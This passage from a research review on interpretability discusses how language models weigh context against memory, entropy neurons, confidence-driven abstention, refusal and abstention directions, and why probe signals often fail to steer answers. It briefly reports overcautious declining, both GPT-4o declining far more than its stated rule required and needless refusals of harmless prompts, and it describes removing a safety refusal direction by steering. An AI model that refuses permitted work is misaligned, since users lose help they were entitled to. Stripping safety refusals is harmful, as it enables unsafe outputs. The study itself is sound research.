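where $x$ is the value along $u$, $c$ is the strength of the answer in the context and $m$ is the strength of the remembered answer. Let $c$ be 2, and let $x$ be 0 in every prompt without an instruction. The model then follows the context on an obscure fact with $m = 1$ and its memory on a famous fact with $m = 5$. Setting $x$ to 6 or −6 would force either answer on both facts, yet $x$ had nothing to do with the difference between the model's own choices.

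This is plausible, since Wu and colleagues found that models adopt a document's answer less often when they assign a high probability to their own. To test it, researchers could record the value along $u$ in prompts that contain a contradiction but no instruction, and check whether it predicts which answer the model gives. They could then fix the value at its average and check whether the model's choices vary less. So far, the results show that the direction can control the choice, but not that it usually does.

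### Entropy neurons and copying

Other researchers have looked for control in much smaller components called neurons. Each neuron is one unit inside an MLP. It computes a single number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector scaled by that number to the residual stream. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied a few neurons in the last layer that change how confident the model is but have little effect on which token it ranks first.

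These "entropy neurons" write almost entirely in directions that have almost no direct effect on the logits. But just before computing the logits, the network rescales the hidden state to a standard size. If a neuron has made the state longer, the rescaling shrinks its other components, including those that determine the logits. Suppose two tokens have logits of 4 and 2, and so probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. If the neurons double the length of the state, the logits fall to 2 and 1, and the probabilities become 0.73 and 0.27. The entropy rises from 0.53 to 0.84 bits, but the same token remains the most likely.

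Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small sequences in which the same 100 tokens occur twice. The model became very confident in the second half, where it could copy from the first. The researchers tracked six entropy neurons at every position and found that the activation of four changed considerably once the repetition began. When they capped one neuron at its average from the first half, entropy in the second half fell by up to 70%, which showed that the neuron had been limiting the model's confidence in copying. The experiment tracks a signal token by token and shows that it affects the model's confidence, not its choice between context and memory.

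Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, tested whether entropy neurons also influence the choice between context and memory. They first had a model complete a phrase such as "Paris is the capital of" and took its answer as what it had learned. They then put a false statement before the phrase, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The false answers were objects of the right kind to which the model assigned the lowest probability. A reply of "Italy" counts as relying on context, "France" as relying on memory, and anything else as neither.

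They then ablated the entropy neurons in the last layer by fixing each activation at its average over all the prompts. In Phi-1.5, a Microsoft model, these were 12 of 8,192 neurons. For comparison, they ablated 100 equally large random sets of other neurons. The table shows how often the type of answer changed, with the average for random sets in brackets.

| Model | All answers that changed type | From neither to context | From memory to context |
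|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 2.5% (0.3%) | 0.4% (0.2%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% | 6.2% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.9%) |
| GPT-2 | 0.3% | 3.3% (0.4%) | 0.0% (1.2%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1% | 2.0% (0.7%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5% | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.2% (0.6%) |

Each of the last two columns gives a share of the answers that were originally of that column's type. Only 0.5% of all Llama's answers changed, so answers that matched neither source can't have made up more than about 6% of the total. The 6.2% in the table therefore corresponds to well under 1% of Llama's prompts.

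Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from the context in favour of memory. In most of the models, ablating these neurons affected copying more than ablating random ones did, but there is little evidence that they favour memory. Only Mistral clearly shifted from memory to context after the ablation, and Phi-1.5 did so slightly. In the other three models, ablating entropy neurons caused fewer such shifts than ablating random neurons. The total number of changes in Mistral and Pythia was also not exceptional, since 7% to 9% of the random sets caused at least as many.

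The experiment may have understated the neurons' influence. The models always chose their most probable token, and entropy neurons hardly affect which token that is. If ablation raised the probability of "Italy" from 0.73 to 0.88, the model would copy more often when sampling its answers, but this test would record no change. The ablation may also have left much of the neurons' usual activity in place, because Tighidet and colleagues replaced each neuron's value with its average over prompts that all contain a repeated phrase. Stolfo and colleagues used the average from text without repetition. Setting each neuron to three standard deviations above its average (or to its highest recorded value, if that was lower) changed the type of 99.5% of Llama's answers, but results at such extreme values don't show what the neurons normally do.

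### Following the choice through a longer text

Minder and colleagues intervened at one token, just before a short answer. An explanation of several sentences may draw on the passage in one place and on memory in another. In *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025) extended the method to track both sources at every token of an explanation.

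They argue that one direction isn't enough because the two sources don't always compete. Suppose a single number records the strength of the context minus the strength of memory. It would be 1 if the strengths were 5 and 4, and also if they were 1 and 0, although memory contributes a lot in one case and nothing in the other. They therefore learned two directions at right angles, one for context and one for memory. If a token's hidden state has the values $c_i$ and $p_i$ along them, without their signs, the share for memory is

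$$\alpha_i^{p} = \frac{p_i}{c_i + p_i}$$

and the share for context is the remainder.

In tests with three models and four sets of questions, explanations drew on both the context and the model's memory, with a slight preference for memory. Near the final answer, they shifted towards the context if the two sources conflicted and towards memory if they agreed. Explanations with hallucinations strongly favoured memory. Islam and colleagues also report that intervening on the memory direction reduced hallucinations, which is evidence that this direction affects what the model writes.

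The reading at each token is harder to trust. The two shares always add up to 1, so the score is again a single number. Values of 5 and 5 give the same shares as values of 0.1 and 0.1, which is the kind of ambiguity the second direction was meant to remove. Islam and colleagues also learned the directions from the last token of each explanation but applied them to all earlier tokens, where the same direction could mean something else. When both sources support the same answer, no label shows which one the model used, so a reading that favours memory is hard to check.

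A simpler detector, ReDeEP, also gives every new token one score for its use of the context and another for its use of memory. The context score measures how similar the token's hidden state is to the states of the context tokens that receive the most attention. The memory score measures how much each MLP changes the prediction, as read with the Logit Lens. ReDeEP averages its token scores to predict whether an answer contains a hallucination, so the order of the tokens doesn't affect the result. An accurate prediction also doesn't show that any single token's score identifies whether that token came from the context or from memory. *SEReDeEP* (Wang, 2025) replaces the context and memory scores with scores based on semantic entropy probes.

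Minder and colleagues therefore have the best evidence of control, but only at one point in the text. Islam and colleagues follow the signal token by token, but without an independent check on each reading. Researchers could get such a check by keeping the text generated up to a given token, replacing a value in the passage, and having the model continue many times. The share of continuations that adopt the new value would measure how much the answer still depends on the passage at that token. If the internal reading rose and fell with that share, it would be good evidence that the reading tracks context reliance during generation.

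## Whether models act on their confidence

Minder and colleagues could make a model answer from context or from memory by setting one internal value, but they didn't show that the model normally uses this value to choose. Studies of confidence face the same problem. Declining to answer is a good behaviour to test, because a model that acts on its confidence should decline when it is unsure. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured confidence before giving models the option to decline. They then altered one model's internal states and gave several models different rules for when to decline.

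### Confidence measured before the option to decline

In the first phase, models answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each and no way to decline. GPT-4o got 63.7% right. The researchers used the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. They calibrated it by dividing the logits by a constant, so that, for example, about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right. The constant for GPT-4o was 4.1, fitted on a separate set of questions. If two options have logits 8.2 apart, this lowers the likelier option's probability from 0.9997 to 0.88.

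In the second phase, the same questions came with a fifth option, to decline to answer. GPT-4o was told that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. It declined 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the others right.

Confidence from the first phase is a better predictor than confidence from the second, because the option to decline takes probability away from the four answers. In the second phase, a low probability for the best answer could result from the model's tendency to decline rather than cause it.

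Kumaran and colleagues modelled the choice with a logistic regression, which one can write as

$$P(\text{decline}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(T - C)/\tau}}$$

Here $C$ is the confidence from the first phase and $T$ is the threshold, the confidence at which the model declines half the time. The policy temperature $\tau$ measures how gradually the probability of declining changes around the threshold. With confidence as the only predictor, the coefficients for GPT-4o give $T = 0.56$ and $\tau = 0.21$. The model declines with probability 0.69 at a confidence of 0.4 and 0.24 at a confidence of 0.8. If $\tau$ were 0.02, these probabilities would be almost exactly 1 and 0.

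The researchers report a threshold of 0.77 instead of 0.56. Their largest regression gives about 0.77 for a question with average values on the other predictors. The threshold is not a precise estimate, because adding a few weak predictors to the regression moves it by 0.2.

### How much confidence explains

The other predictors were question difficulty, accessibility of knowledge and surface meaning. Difficulty was the share of correct answers GPT-4o gave across 20 runs with the options in different orders. Accessibility was the similarity between the question and the text that a Wikipedia search returned. Ten numbers from an embedding model summarised the question's surface meaning.

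| Predictor used alone | Pseudo-$R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.106 |
| Question difficulty | 0.019 |
| Surface meaning | 0.017 |
| Accessibility of knowledge | 0.005 |

Pseudo-$R^2$ measures how much a predictor improves on always predicting the average rate. In a regression with all the predictors, raising confidence by one standard deviation changed the log-odds of declining by 0.99, about ten times the effect of difficulty, accessibility or the strongest measure of surface meaning.

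Confidence is clearly the best of the four predictors, but a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.106 means it predicts individual choices only modestly. Some of the other predictors were also measured poorly. The Wikipedia search failed for 32% of the questions, which all got an accessibility score of 0, and the ten numbers kept only 23% of the variation in the embeddings. Comparing confidence with a classifier trained on the full text of the questions would have been a harder test.

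Confidence also predicted whether Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B declined to answer. The researchers left out Llama 3.1 70B because it declined only 4% of the questions, so the finding applies to models that decline fairly often.

The researchers also asked each model, in a separate prompt, how likely its earlier answer was to be correct. These ratings were worse than calibrated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, but in all four models they improved predictions of whether the model would decline to answer. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that models evaluate their answers with a partly separate signal. However, if the ratings and calibrated confidence were both noisy measurements of a single signal, each would still improve the predictions.

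### Changing the hidden state and the rule

The third phase used Gemma, because steering requires access to hidden states. For each question, the researchers computed the margin between the best answer and the option to decline:

$$m = \max_{i \in \{1,\dots,4\}} C_i - C_{\text{decline}}$$

They selected 25 questions with a large margin and 25 with a small one, all of which Gemma had answered correctly. In the first group, the best answer had an average probability of 0.64 and declining had 0.12. In the second, the averages were 0.29 and 0.27. They subtracted the second group's average hidden state from the first group's to get the steering vector.

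They then added this vector, or its opposite, to Gemma's hidden states on 500 other questions. The added vector was at most about 6% as long as the hidden state. Gemma declined about 28% of the questions without steering, 66.5% when steered most strongly towards a small margin, and 7.0% when steered most strongly towards a large one.

In the fourth phase, the researchers left the hidden states alone and told the models to decline whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose, but confidence from the first phase still mattered about as much as the instruction. In percentage points, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline when the stated threshold was

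$$T_{50} = 1.80\,C - 97.6$$

For a confidence of 80%, $T_{50}$ is about 46%. A model that followed the rule exactly would answer every question at this confidence and threshold, but GPT-4o declined half of them, so it was far more cautious than the rule required.

Gemma hardly responded to the original wording of the rule, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept one that made it decline every question at a threshold of 100%. This was a reasonable way to produce the behaviour, but it means Gemma's result depends on a prompt chosen because it worked.

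The fourth phase is good evidence that models combine an instruction with something related to their confidence. But the researchers changed only the instruction in that phase, so the causal evidence that confidence itself affects behavior comes from the steering experiment.

### Confidence or a general tendency to decline

The steering vector might not represent confidence alone, because the margin also includes the probability of declining. Suppose the best answer has a probability of 0.30, the other three answers have 0.30 in total, and declining has 0.40. If steering only makes declining less likely, these probabilities might become 0.43, 0.43 and 0.14. The model now answers, but the best answer still has half of the four answers' combined probability, so the model's confidence in it relative to the other answers has not changed.

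Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67.1% of the steering effect to changes in confidence and 26.2% to changes in the policy for declining. However, they measure the change in confidence by the change in the margin, so the whole shift in the example above would count as a change in confidence. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it declined whenever the margin was negative. The measure is therefore very close to the decision it is supposed to explain.

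Other research suggests that a general tendency to decline exists. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared three reasons for declining: an unclear question, missing knowledge and an unsafe request. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in the relevant detail. For example, "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is unclear because several films have that title, and adding "2006" makes it clear. For missing knowledge, they replaced a real name with an invented one.

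For each reason to decline, they averaged the hidden states of 64 prompts that a model should decline and subtracted the average for 64 matching prompts that it should answer. They scaled the resulting abstention direction to length 1 and tested it on 128 new pairs. Adding one of these directions in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B made the model decline more often, including on questions it should have answered, and subtracting it made the model decline less often. Random directions had no systematic effect.

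The directions for missing knowledge and for safety each affected all three kinds of declining, while the direction for unclear questions affected declining for missing knowledge but not for safety. In one case, Itai and colleagues asked Qwen who played a character who isn't in the film *When We First Met*. Qwen normally replied that it didn't recall her, but when they subtracted the safety direction, it named a nonexistent actress. The intervention can't have given Qwen any knowledge of the character. But Qwen's written reasoning also became more assertive, so the direction may affect confidence as well as the decision to decline.

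The directions overlap slightly, with cosines of 0.09 to 0.19, well above those of random directions. At the strength used in the main tests, 16 units, adding the safety direction moves the state about 3 units along the direction for missing knowledge. Overlap alone doesn't explain why the safety direction affects unclear questions but not the reverse, since a cosine is the same both ways. The difference may be because Qwen refused every unsafe request without steering, and a weak push the other way may not have been enough to change any of those refusals.

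Two other studies also found both shared and separate components. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that the two types of refusal share a dominant direction and that features specific to each type emerge in the last layers. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 geometrically different refusal directions and found that steering along any of them gave a similar trade-off between justified and needless refusals. Removing the safety direction almost eliminated needless refusals of harmless prompts, but the model still declined 30% to 50% of requests in several categories unrelated to safety.

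An abstention direction may also represent the wording of a refusal. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a small Qwen model opened nearly all its refusals with a phrase about its knowledge cutoff, and the probe for refusals mostly detected that opening. Similarly, Han and colleagues' probes detected the next option instead of the final answer. In the experiment on Gemma, declining meant writing "5", so the steering vector might partly represent a tendency to write that token. The researchers balanced the answers 1 to 4 across the two groups, but "5" was more than twice as probable in the group with small margins.

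The steering experiment therefore shows that an internal direction controls how often Gemma declines, but not that this direction represents confidence. A better test would build the vector from the first phase, where the model has no option to decline, and check that it makes the four answer probabilities more or less concentrated. If the vector then changed how often the model declined in the second phase, confidence would be a much more likely cause. (Kumaran and colleagues chose states from the second phase so that the vector would match the setting in which they used it.)

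The decision to answer can also change when stated confidence hardly does. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked 12 models questions that nobody can reliably answer in advance, such as whether a share price will be higher in ten trading days. The models could give a probability, search the web or decline. They gave a probability 6.5% of the time when shown only the question and 54.0% of the time when also shown a panel of market indicators, although the probabilities barely changed. When first asked whether the question was knowable, they classified it as unknowable 90% of the time, and in those cases they almost never gave a probability.

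Aggarwal interprets this as the models failing to act on what they can judge correctly. But only 7.5% of the responses with the full panel gave a probability at least 15 points away from 50%, and a reply of "52%" to a near coin-flip question is not overconfident. The result is better evidence that whether a model answers or declines depends on how the question is presented as well as on confidence.

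### Stated confidence during reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning could act on its confidence at every step, for instance by checking a step when its confidence is low. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor In Situ* (Theron, 2026) tested whether stated confidence falls when a step is wrong. Four models with 7 to 14.7 billion parameters solved mathematics problems. After each step, they wrote their confidence, as a percentage, that the step was correct and, separately, that all the steps so far were correct.

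The analysis uses problems that a model solved in some attempts but not in others. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 located the first wrong step in each attempt without seeing the percentages, and Theron counted that step and all later ones as invalid. The table shows how well stated confidence in the reasoning so far separated valid from invalid steps.

| Model | Average confidence at the first error | AUROC, all steps | AUROC, steps with the same number | AUROC of the step number alone |
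|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.1% | 0.508 | 0.537 | 0.692 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.2% | 0.600 | 0.561 | 0.708 |
| Mistral-7B | 99.2% | 0.526 | 0.525 | 0.739 |
| Phi-4 (14.7B) | 99.9% | 0.502 | 0.500 | 0.706 |

Stated confidence was close to useless, with AUROCs from 0.502 to 0.600. Counting the steps worked better, because later steps are more likely to come after an error. This effect also explains part of Llama's 0.600, which falls to 0.561 when only steps with the same number are compared. Confidence fell by 10 points or more at the first error in 8.7% of Llama's cases and in less than 2% of the other models' cases.

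Claude sometimes marks the wrong step as the first error. On a benchmark with human labels, it found the exact step in 85 of 100 faulty solutions. But average confidence was also about 95% or higher on the steps just before and after the marked error, so misplaced labels can't explain why no large drop appeared.

### Inserting doubt into the text

Theron then cut off a solution just after its first wrong step, replaced both of the model's own percentages with 95%, 50% or 10%, and had the model continue eight times. In another condition, he kept the model's percentages and added a sentence saying that the step seemed to contain an error. He also set the percentages to 95% or 10% after valid steps. The table gives the share of continuations that reached the right answer.

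| Model | Wrong step, 95% | Wrong step, 10% | Wrong step, error sentence | Valid step, 95% | Valid step, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 37.0% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 35.2% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 13.3% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 43.0% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

All four models corrected more errors after a confidence rating of 10% than after one of 95%. The two ratings have the same format, so the number must have caused the difference. An explicit sentence about an error led to even more corrections. When the prompt also told the models to re-examine their work if confidence in the reasoning so far was below 50%, the 10% rating led to a correct answer in 38.0% of Qwen's continuations, 32.5% of Llama's, 9.4% of Mistral's and 38.5% of Phi-4's.

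The same doubt also made the models abandon valid reasoning. For Llama without the extra instruction, a low rating raised the success rate by 10.2 points after wrong steps and lowered it by 13.0 points after valid ones. Inserting doubt whenever an outside checker flags a step would therefore help Llama only if more than 56% of the flags were right (13.0/(10.2 + 13.0)).

The models seem to react to a low rating whether or not the step is wrong. Given the instruction to re-examine and a 10% rating, Llama wrote words such as "wait" or "mistake" in 92.3% of continuations after a wrong step and 91.7% after a valid one. Phi-4 did so in 83.5% of continuations in both cases.

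### Responding to doubt without reporting it

A model can respond to a low rating without having any internal estimate of its own errors. The rating is part of the text, so it can affect later predictions through attention, as any other words can. If doubt often came before a correction in the training text, the model can produce a correction by continuing that pattern.

For a model to report its own doubt, its hidden states must differ between valid and invalid steps, and that difference must affect the confidence percentage it writes. Suppose a model has an internal error signal but always writes "97%", and it rechecks its work 10% of the time after a high rating and 40% of the time after a low one. A researcher can make it recheck more often by inserting a low rating, but the model will never write one itself. An instruction to recheck work rated below 50% will therefore have no effect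 unless someone else supplies the rating.

Theron considers three explanations for the uninformative ratings. The models may be unable to detect the errors, they may be inclined to affirm what they have just written, or they may have an internal signal that doesn't affect the percentages they write. Phi-4's ratings were no better than those of models half its size, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because a model that nearly always writes 100% will have an AUROC of about 0.5 whatever its hidden states contain.

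Lu, Pan and colleagues' probes separated valid from invalid reasoning well in the same Llama and Qwen models, which makes it less likely that these models can't detect errors at all. But they used different texts, and position in the text may have raised the probes' scores. Theron didn't train probes or compare the stated percentages with token probabilities, so his results show that the models' written reports failed, but not that the models lacked an internal signal. Even if such a signal exists, steering with it might not correct the answer.

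Researchers could test whether the models tend to affirm their own text by asking for the rating in a separate prompt. Theron proposes showing a model its own unfinished solution without the earlier percentages and asking whether the last step is valid. Kumaran and colleagues collected ratings in a separate prompt, and these helped predict when models would decline to answer, but the ratings were for finished answers to factual questions and came from larger models.

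## Signals that can be read but not used to change the answer

If a model has an internal signal that its answer is wrong, researchers can try to correct the answer by changing the signal. Most attempts have failed. The model may not use the signal, but an attempt can also fail for several other reasons, and these causes are easiest to separate in a small network whose task is fully known.

### Counting brackets and matching them

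Nesting depth can be decoded from the bracket networks of Sharma and colleagues, but removing it left accuracy unchanged. Blocking attention to the matching bracket almost eliminated accuracy on distant pairs. In a string such as ([{}]), the depth after each bracket is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0. To choose the right closing bracket, a network must find the last bracket that is still open and match its type. Knowing the depth isn't enough, because the open bracket at depth 2 could be of any type.

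The four harder versions of the task had up to 40 types of bracket and a depth of up to 18. The networks chose the right closing bracket for more than 99.8% of distant pairs, and a probe explained 71% to 89% of the variance in depth. (The correlation of 0.67 in the paper's main text seems to come from an easier version.)

Together, the probe and the two interventions support the claim that the network stores depth but doesn't use it to choose the bracket. The collapse after blocking the link shows that the researchers' measure could detect damage.

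The researchers also tested distance, meaning how far apart two brackets are in the nesting. They removed different numbers of directions from the 64-dimensional hidden state and recorded the loss in accuracy:

| Directions removed | Loss with the probe's directions | Loss with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

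Removing the probe's directions did less harm than removing random ones, so the network seems to depend on them less than on most directions. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the network can't be using distance in a form spread over many directions. This is too strong, because the average harm from removing 16 directions was already 0.316 and the results varied widely. Jiang recommends refitting the probe to check how much information about distance remains, which Sharma and colleagues didn't do.

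A signal that is unused at one stage of the computation may also still be used at another. The probes read the state after the last layer, when attention has already found the matching bracket. If the researchers removed the probes' directions there too, as their description suggests, the removal couldn't have affected how attention found the bracket. When they instead removed the directions inside the attention calculation, attention to the right bracket fell by between 0.778 and 0.890. They don't report a control that removed random directions in this test, so part of the drop may come from removing so many directions at once.

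Ablation in the residual stream also missed a variable that the network must use, the type of the open bracket. The final hidden state has to contain the type, because the network computes its output from that state. A probe recovered the type perfectly, yet removing the probe's direction had far less effect than blocking the attention link. Since this kind of ablation can leave a necessary variable largely intact, the lack of effect for depth is weaker evidence than it first appears.

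### Medical errors that steering didn't correct

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tried to correct errors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model answered each question from a set of medical exams ten times, writing out its reasoning. Liu labelled a wrong answer "overthinking" if it was longer than 200 tokens and the model got the same question right in at least six of the ten attempts. Over 99% of wrong answers were that long, so the label mostly marks occasional errors on questions the model can usually answer. These errors seem like good candidates for correction by a small change to the model's activations.

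A linear probe on the last token of the finished answer distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing "other". The 71.6% is described in the abstract as balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two classes, but the balanced accuracy in the detailed results is 62.3%. The probe caught only 34% of overthinking errors. Another probe separated overthinking errors from correct answers with up to 81.5% accuracy.

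To build a steering vector, Liu subtracted the average hidden state of overthinking errors from that of right answers and scaled the difference to length 1. He added this vector at every token while the model wrote. At the main strength, the added vector was about 17% as long as the hidden state. He tried 29 configurations, including vectors from probe weights, from the end of the prompt and from several layers at once. The table shows some of the results on 1,273 new questions.

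| Steering vector | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Specific to the type of error, one layer | −0.2 |
| Specific to the type of error, three layers | +0.2 |
| Specific to the type of error, five layers | −1.6 |
| From the end of the prompt | +0.2 to +1.6 |
| Shared by all types of error | −12.1 |

No configuration reliably improved accuracy. The 95% interval for the first row runs from −2.8 to +2.4 points, so a small benefit is still possible. Some errors could be corrected, since taking the most common of ten answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Steering was strong enough to change 38% to 56% of the answers in the three conditions examined more closely, but new errors cancelled out or outnumbered the corrections.

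Liu also tested his steering code on a task where it should succeed (a positive control), using it to make the model refuse requests. At the best setting, refusals rose from 4 to 9 of 50 borderline prompts, which shows that the code works. But a refusal is a single choice near the start of a reply, like the choice to decline that Kumaran and colleagues steered in Gemma. A medical answer depends on many steps of reasoning, and the control doesn't show that steering can correct those.

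A fixed vector may fail partly because it shifts every answer by the same amount. Individual hidden states varied two to four times as much as the gap between the averages for right and wrong answers. Suppose right answers average 1 along some direction and wrong ones average 0, but one wrong answer has a value of 4. Adding 1 to every wrong answer makes the averages match, but it moves this one to 5, further from the average right answer. Even when Liu moved overthinking states by the gap between the averages, only 58% ended up closer to the average right answer.

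Liu then tried steering only when a probe on the current token estimated that the model was probably wrong. The probe was trained on finished answers, and during generation it flagged 93% of the tokens. The method therefore steered almost constantly, and it didn't improve accuracy. This shows that a probe that scores well at the last token can still be unreliable while the model is writing.

The signal was still useful for deciding which answers to keep. A correctness probe had an AUROC of 0.610 on the test questions, and keeping the 60% of answers it rated highest raised accuracy by 5.5 points to 72.3%.

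### Removing the error direction

The overthinking direction seems to affect the model's answers, even though steering along it corrects nothing. When Liu removed the direction from the state at layer 16, accuracy fell by 3.6 points, as the model lost 177 right answers and gained 131. Removal should have made no difference if the direction only accompanied errors and nothing later in the network depended on it. Removing each of ten random directions changed accuracy by an average of +0.3 points on a subset of 300 questions, and the worst of them lowered it by 2.0 points.

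The drop is evidence that the model depends on something along this direction, but that may not be the error signal. Suppose the value along the direction is $e + f$, where $e$ marks an error and $f$ is part of a medical fact that the model needs. A probe can use this value to predict errors, but removing the direction deletes both $e$ and $f$. Liu finds the results equally consistent with this kind of overlap and with correct reasoning requiring the direction itself.

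The random directions are also a weak comparison. A random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions usually captures very little of the variation between hidden states, while the difference between two averages may capture much more. Removing the overthinking direction could therefore do more damage just because it changes the state more. A fairer control would remove directions that capture the same amount of variation. A variant that adjusted for the variation within each group lowered accuracy by only 2.1 points, which was not statistically significant.

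The best result came from an edit that varied with the model's state. Liu trained a small nonlinear network to move overthinking states towards the average state for right answers, and accuracy rose from 66.8% to 69.7%. The edit corrected 140 answers and made 104 right answers wrong. Unsteered accuracy varied between 64.0% and 67.4% from run to run, so both this gain and the 3.6-point loss need replication. If the gain holds up, the problem is partly the use of fixed vectors and not only the signal.

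### Predicting an agent's commitment without controlling its action

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied a signal for how committed a model is to its next action. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, move through a grid with walls, a key and a locked door. At each step, the model wrote out its reasoning and chose one of four directions. The researchers interrupted the reasoning at many points, forced a choice, and computed

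$$\text{decisiveness} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln 4}$$

where $H$ is the entropy, in nats, of the probabilities of the four directions. Decisiveness is 0 if all four are equally likely, 0.5 if two share the probability equally, and 1 if one has all of it.

The probability of the action the model eventually took rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The preferred action typically stopped changing about halfway through. A nonlinear probe on the hidden states of the last 12 tokens predicted decisiveness with a Spearman correlation of 0.771, where 1 means that the two rankings agree perfectly. A baseline using only the length of the reasoning reached 0.644, and one using only the position in the text reached 0.371. The hidden states therefore add information beyond these baselines, but length alone accounts for much of the probe's success.

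The researchers then tried to control the action by changing the hidden states of the same tokens:

| Intervention | Action changed to the intended one |
|---|---|
| Adding a direction associated with an action | 3.6% |
| Adding a random direction of equal length | 3.6% |
| Transplanting a few directions from another decision | 0% |
| Transplanting the whole state at the best layer | 20.8% |

Skipping an attention or MLP component at one layer changed the action in up to 29.2% of cases. The ablation did not target a particular action, so these changes show disruption rather than control.

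Okcu and colleagues stress that they had no positive control, because nobody knew of a steering direction that works in this model. The 3.6% result could mean that the direction plays no part in the choice, or that this kind of steering doesn't work at these tokens, so they don't claim that the information in the hidden states is unused.

Editing the text worked much better than steering. Adding a sentence that said the model's second choice was the correct move switched the preferred action to that choice in every case where the probability of the eventual action was below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where it was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed the action in only 9.6% of cases overall. The action could therefore still be changed when steering failed. However, the added sentence is not a positive control for steering, because it affects the model through its input.

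The text outside the 12 tokens may have limited the effect of the whole-state transplant. The reasoning had a median length of 1,480 tokens, and the model could still use all the earlier tokens through attention. If that earlier text supported "left", 12 transplanted states that favour "right" might not be enough to change the choice.

The probe estimates how decided the model is, but the steering interventions tried to change which action it prefers. These are different quantities, because a model can be just as decided when it prefers "left" as when it prefers "right". To test whether the model uses a signal for decisiveness, researchers would have to change that signal and check, for example, whether the model stops reasoning sooner.

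### What a failed intervention can mean

A model may truly not use the signal, but the other explanations call for different follow-up tests:

| Possible reason for the failure | Follow-up test |
|---|---|
| Wrong layer or token | Repeat the intervention elsewhere, or replace the whole state |
| Wrong direction | Compare the probe's direction with directions that change the output |
| Signal spread out or copied | Remove several directions and refit the probe |
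| Damage to other computation | Count corrected and spoiled answers separately |
| Change too small, or behaviour unable to move | Vary the strength and include a positive control |

A probe can easily find the wrong direction for steering. Suppose a state contains the same confidence value twice, as $(c, 10c)$, and the model uses only the first number. A probe that keeps its weights small will rely mostly on the second number, so its direction will be close to $(0.1, 1)$. Adding a vector of length 1 along that direction changes the first number by only about 0.1. Steering would seem to fail even though the probe measures $c$ accurately and the model uses $c$.

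*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks hidden states into many simpler features and separates those that both the probe and the model use from those that only the probe uses. Removing the shared features changed the model's output much more often than removing the same number of random ones. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour.

In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), removing a probe's directions had about as much effect as removing random ones, while intervening on the whole state had much stronger effects. The information could be spread over many directions, or the probe could have found the wrong ones. In the same study, ablating one of the network's two internal states hardly changed token accuracy but reduced the rate of valid paths by 32.5%. A few wrong tokens can make a path invalid, so measuring only token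 accuracy could have missed the damage.

A second route for the same information can also hide the effect of blocking the first. Sharma and colleagues trained small networks to match verbs to their subjects, then blocked the attention link between verb and subject in one layer. Accuracy fell to about chance in three of four networks. In the fourth, some of the information also passed through the other layer, and accuracy collapsed only when they blocked both links.

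*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes more ordinary problems in a study of whether models answer truthfully. Steering at small strengths had no consistent effect, but the model gave no truthful answers in the tested setting even without steering, so the test could only have detected an increase in truthful answers. Adding the same vector every time can also help in some cases and hurt in others, leaving the average unchanged. The study checked for this with a version that chose the vector's sign based on the correct answer.

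A positive control can't rule out all these explanations, but it can stop researchers from drawing too strong a conclusion from a failed method. It did so for Han and colleagues, whose steering failed the control in all 400 cases.

### Steering towards an answer that a decoder can't find

Conversely, a vector can change a model's answer even though a decoder can't find the new answer in the model's hidden states. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested this with function vectors, which make a model perform a task without worked examples. Each vector was the average hidden state for prompts with examples minus the average for prompts without them. Adding one to the hidden states for a prompt about a country, for instance, can make the model name its capital.

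Nadaf tested six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 12 tasks. He counted steering as successful if more than 10% of the answers were right. He counted a task's answers as decodable if, at some layer, the Logit Lens ranked the right token among its top ten for more than 10% of the questions.

| | Lens finds the answer | Lens doesn't find the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Steering succeeds | 58 | 10 |
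| Steering fails | 3 | 1 |

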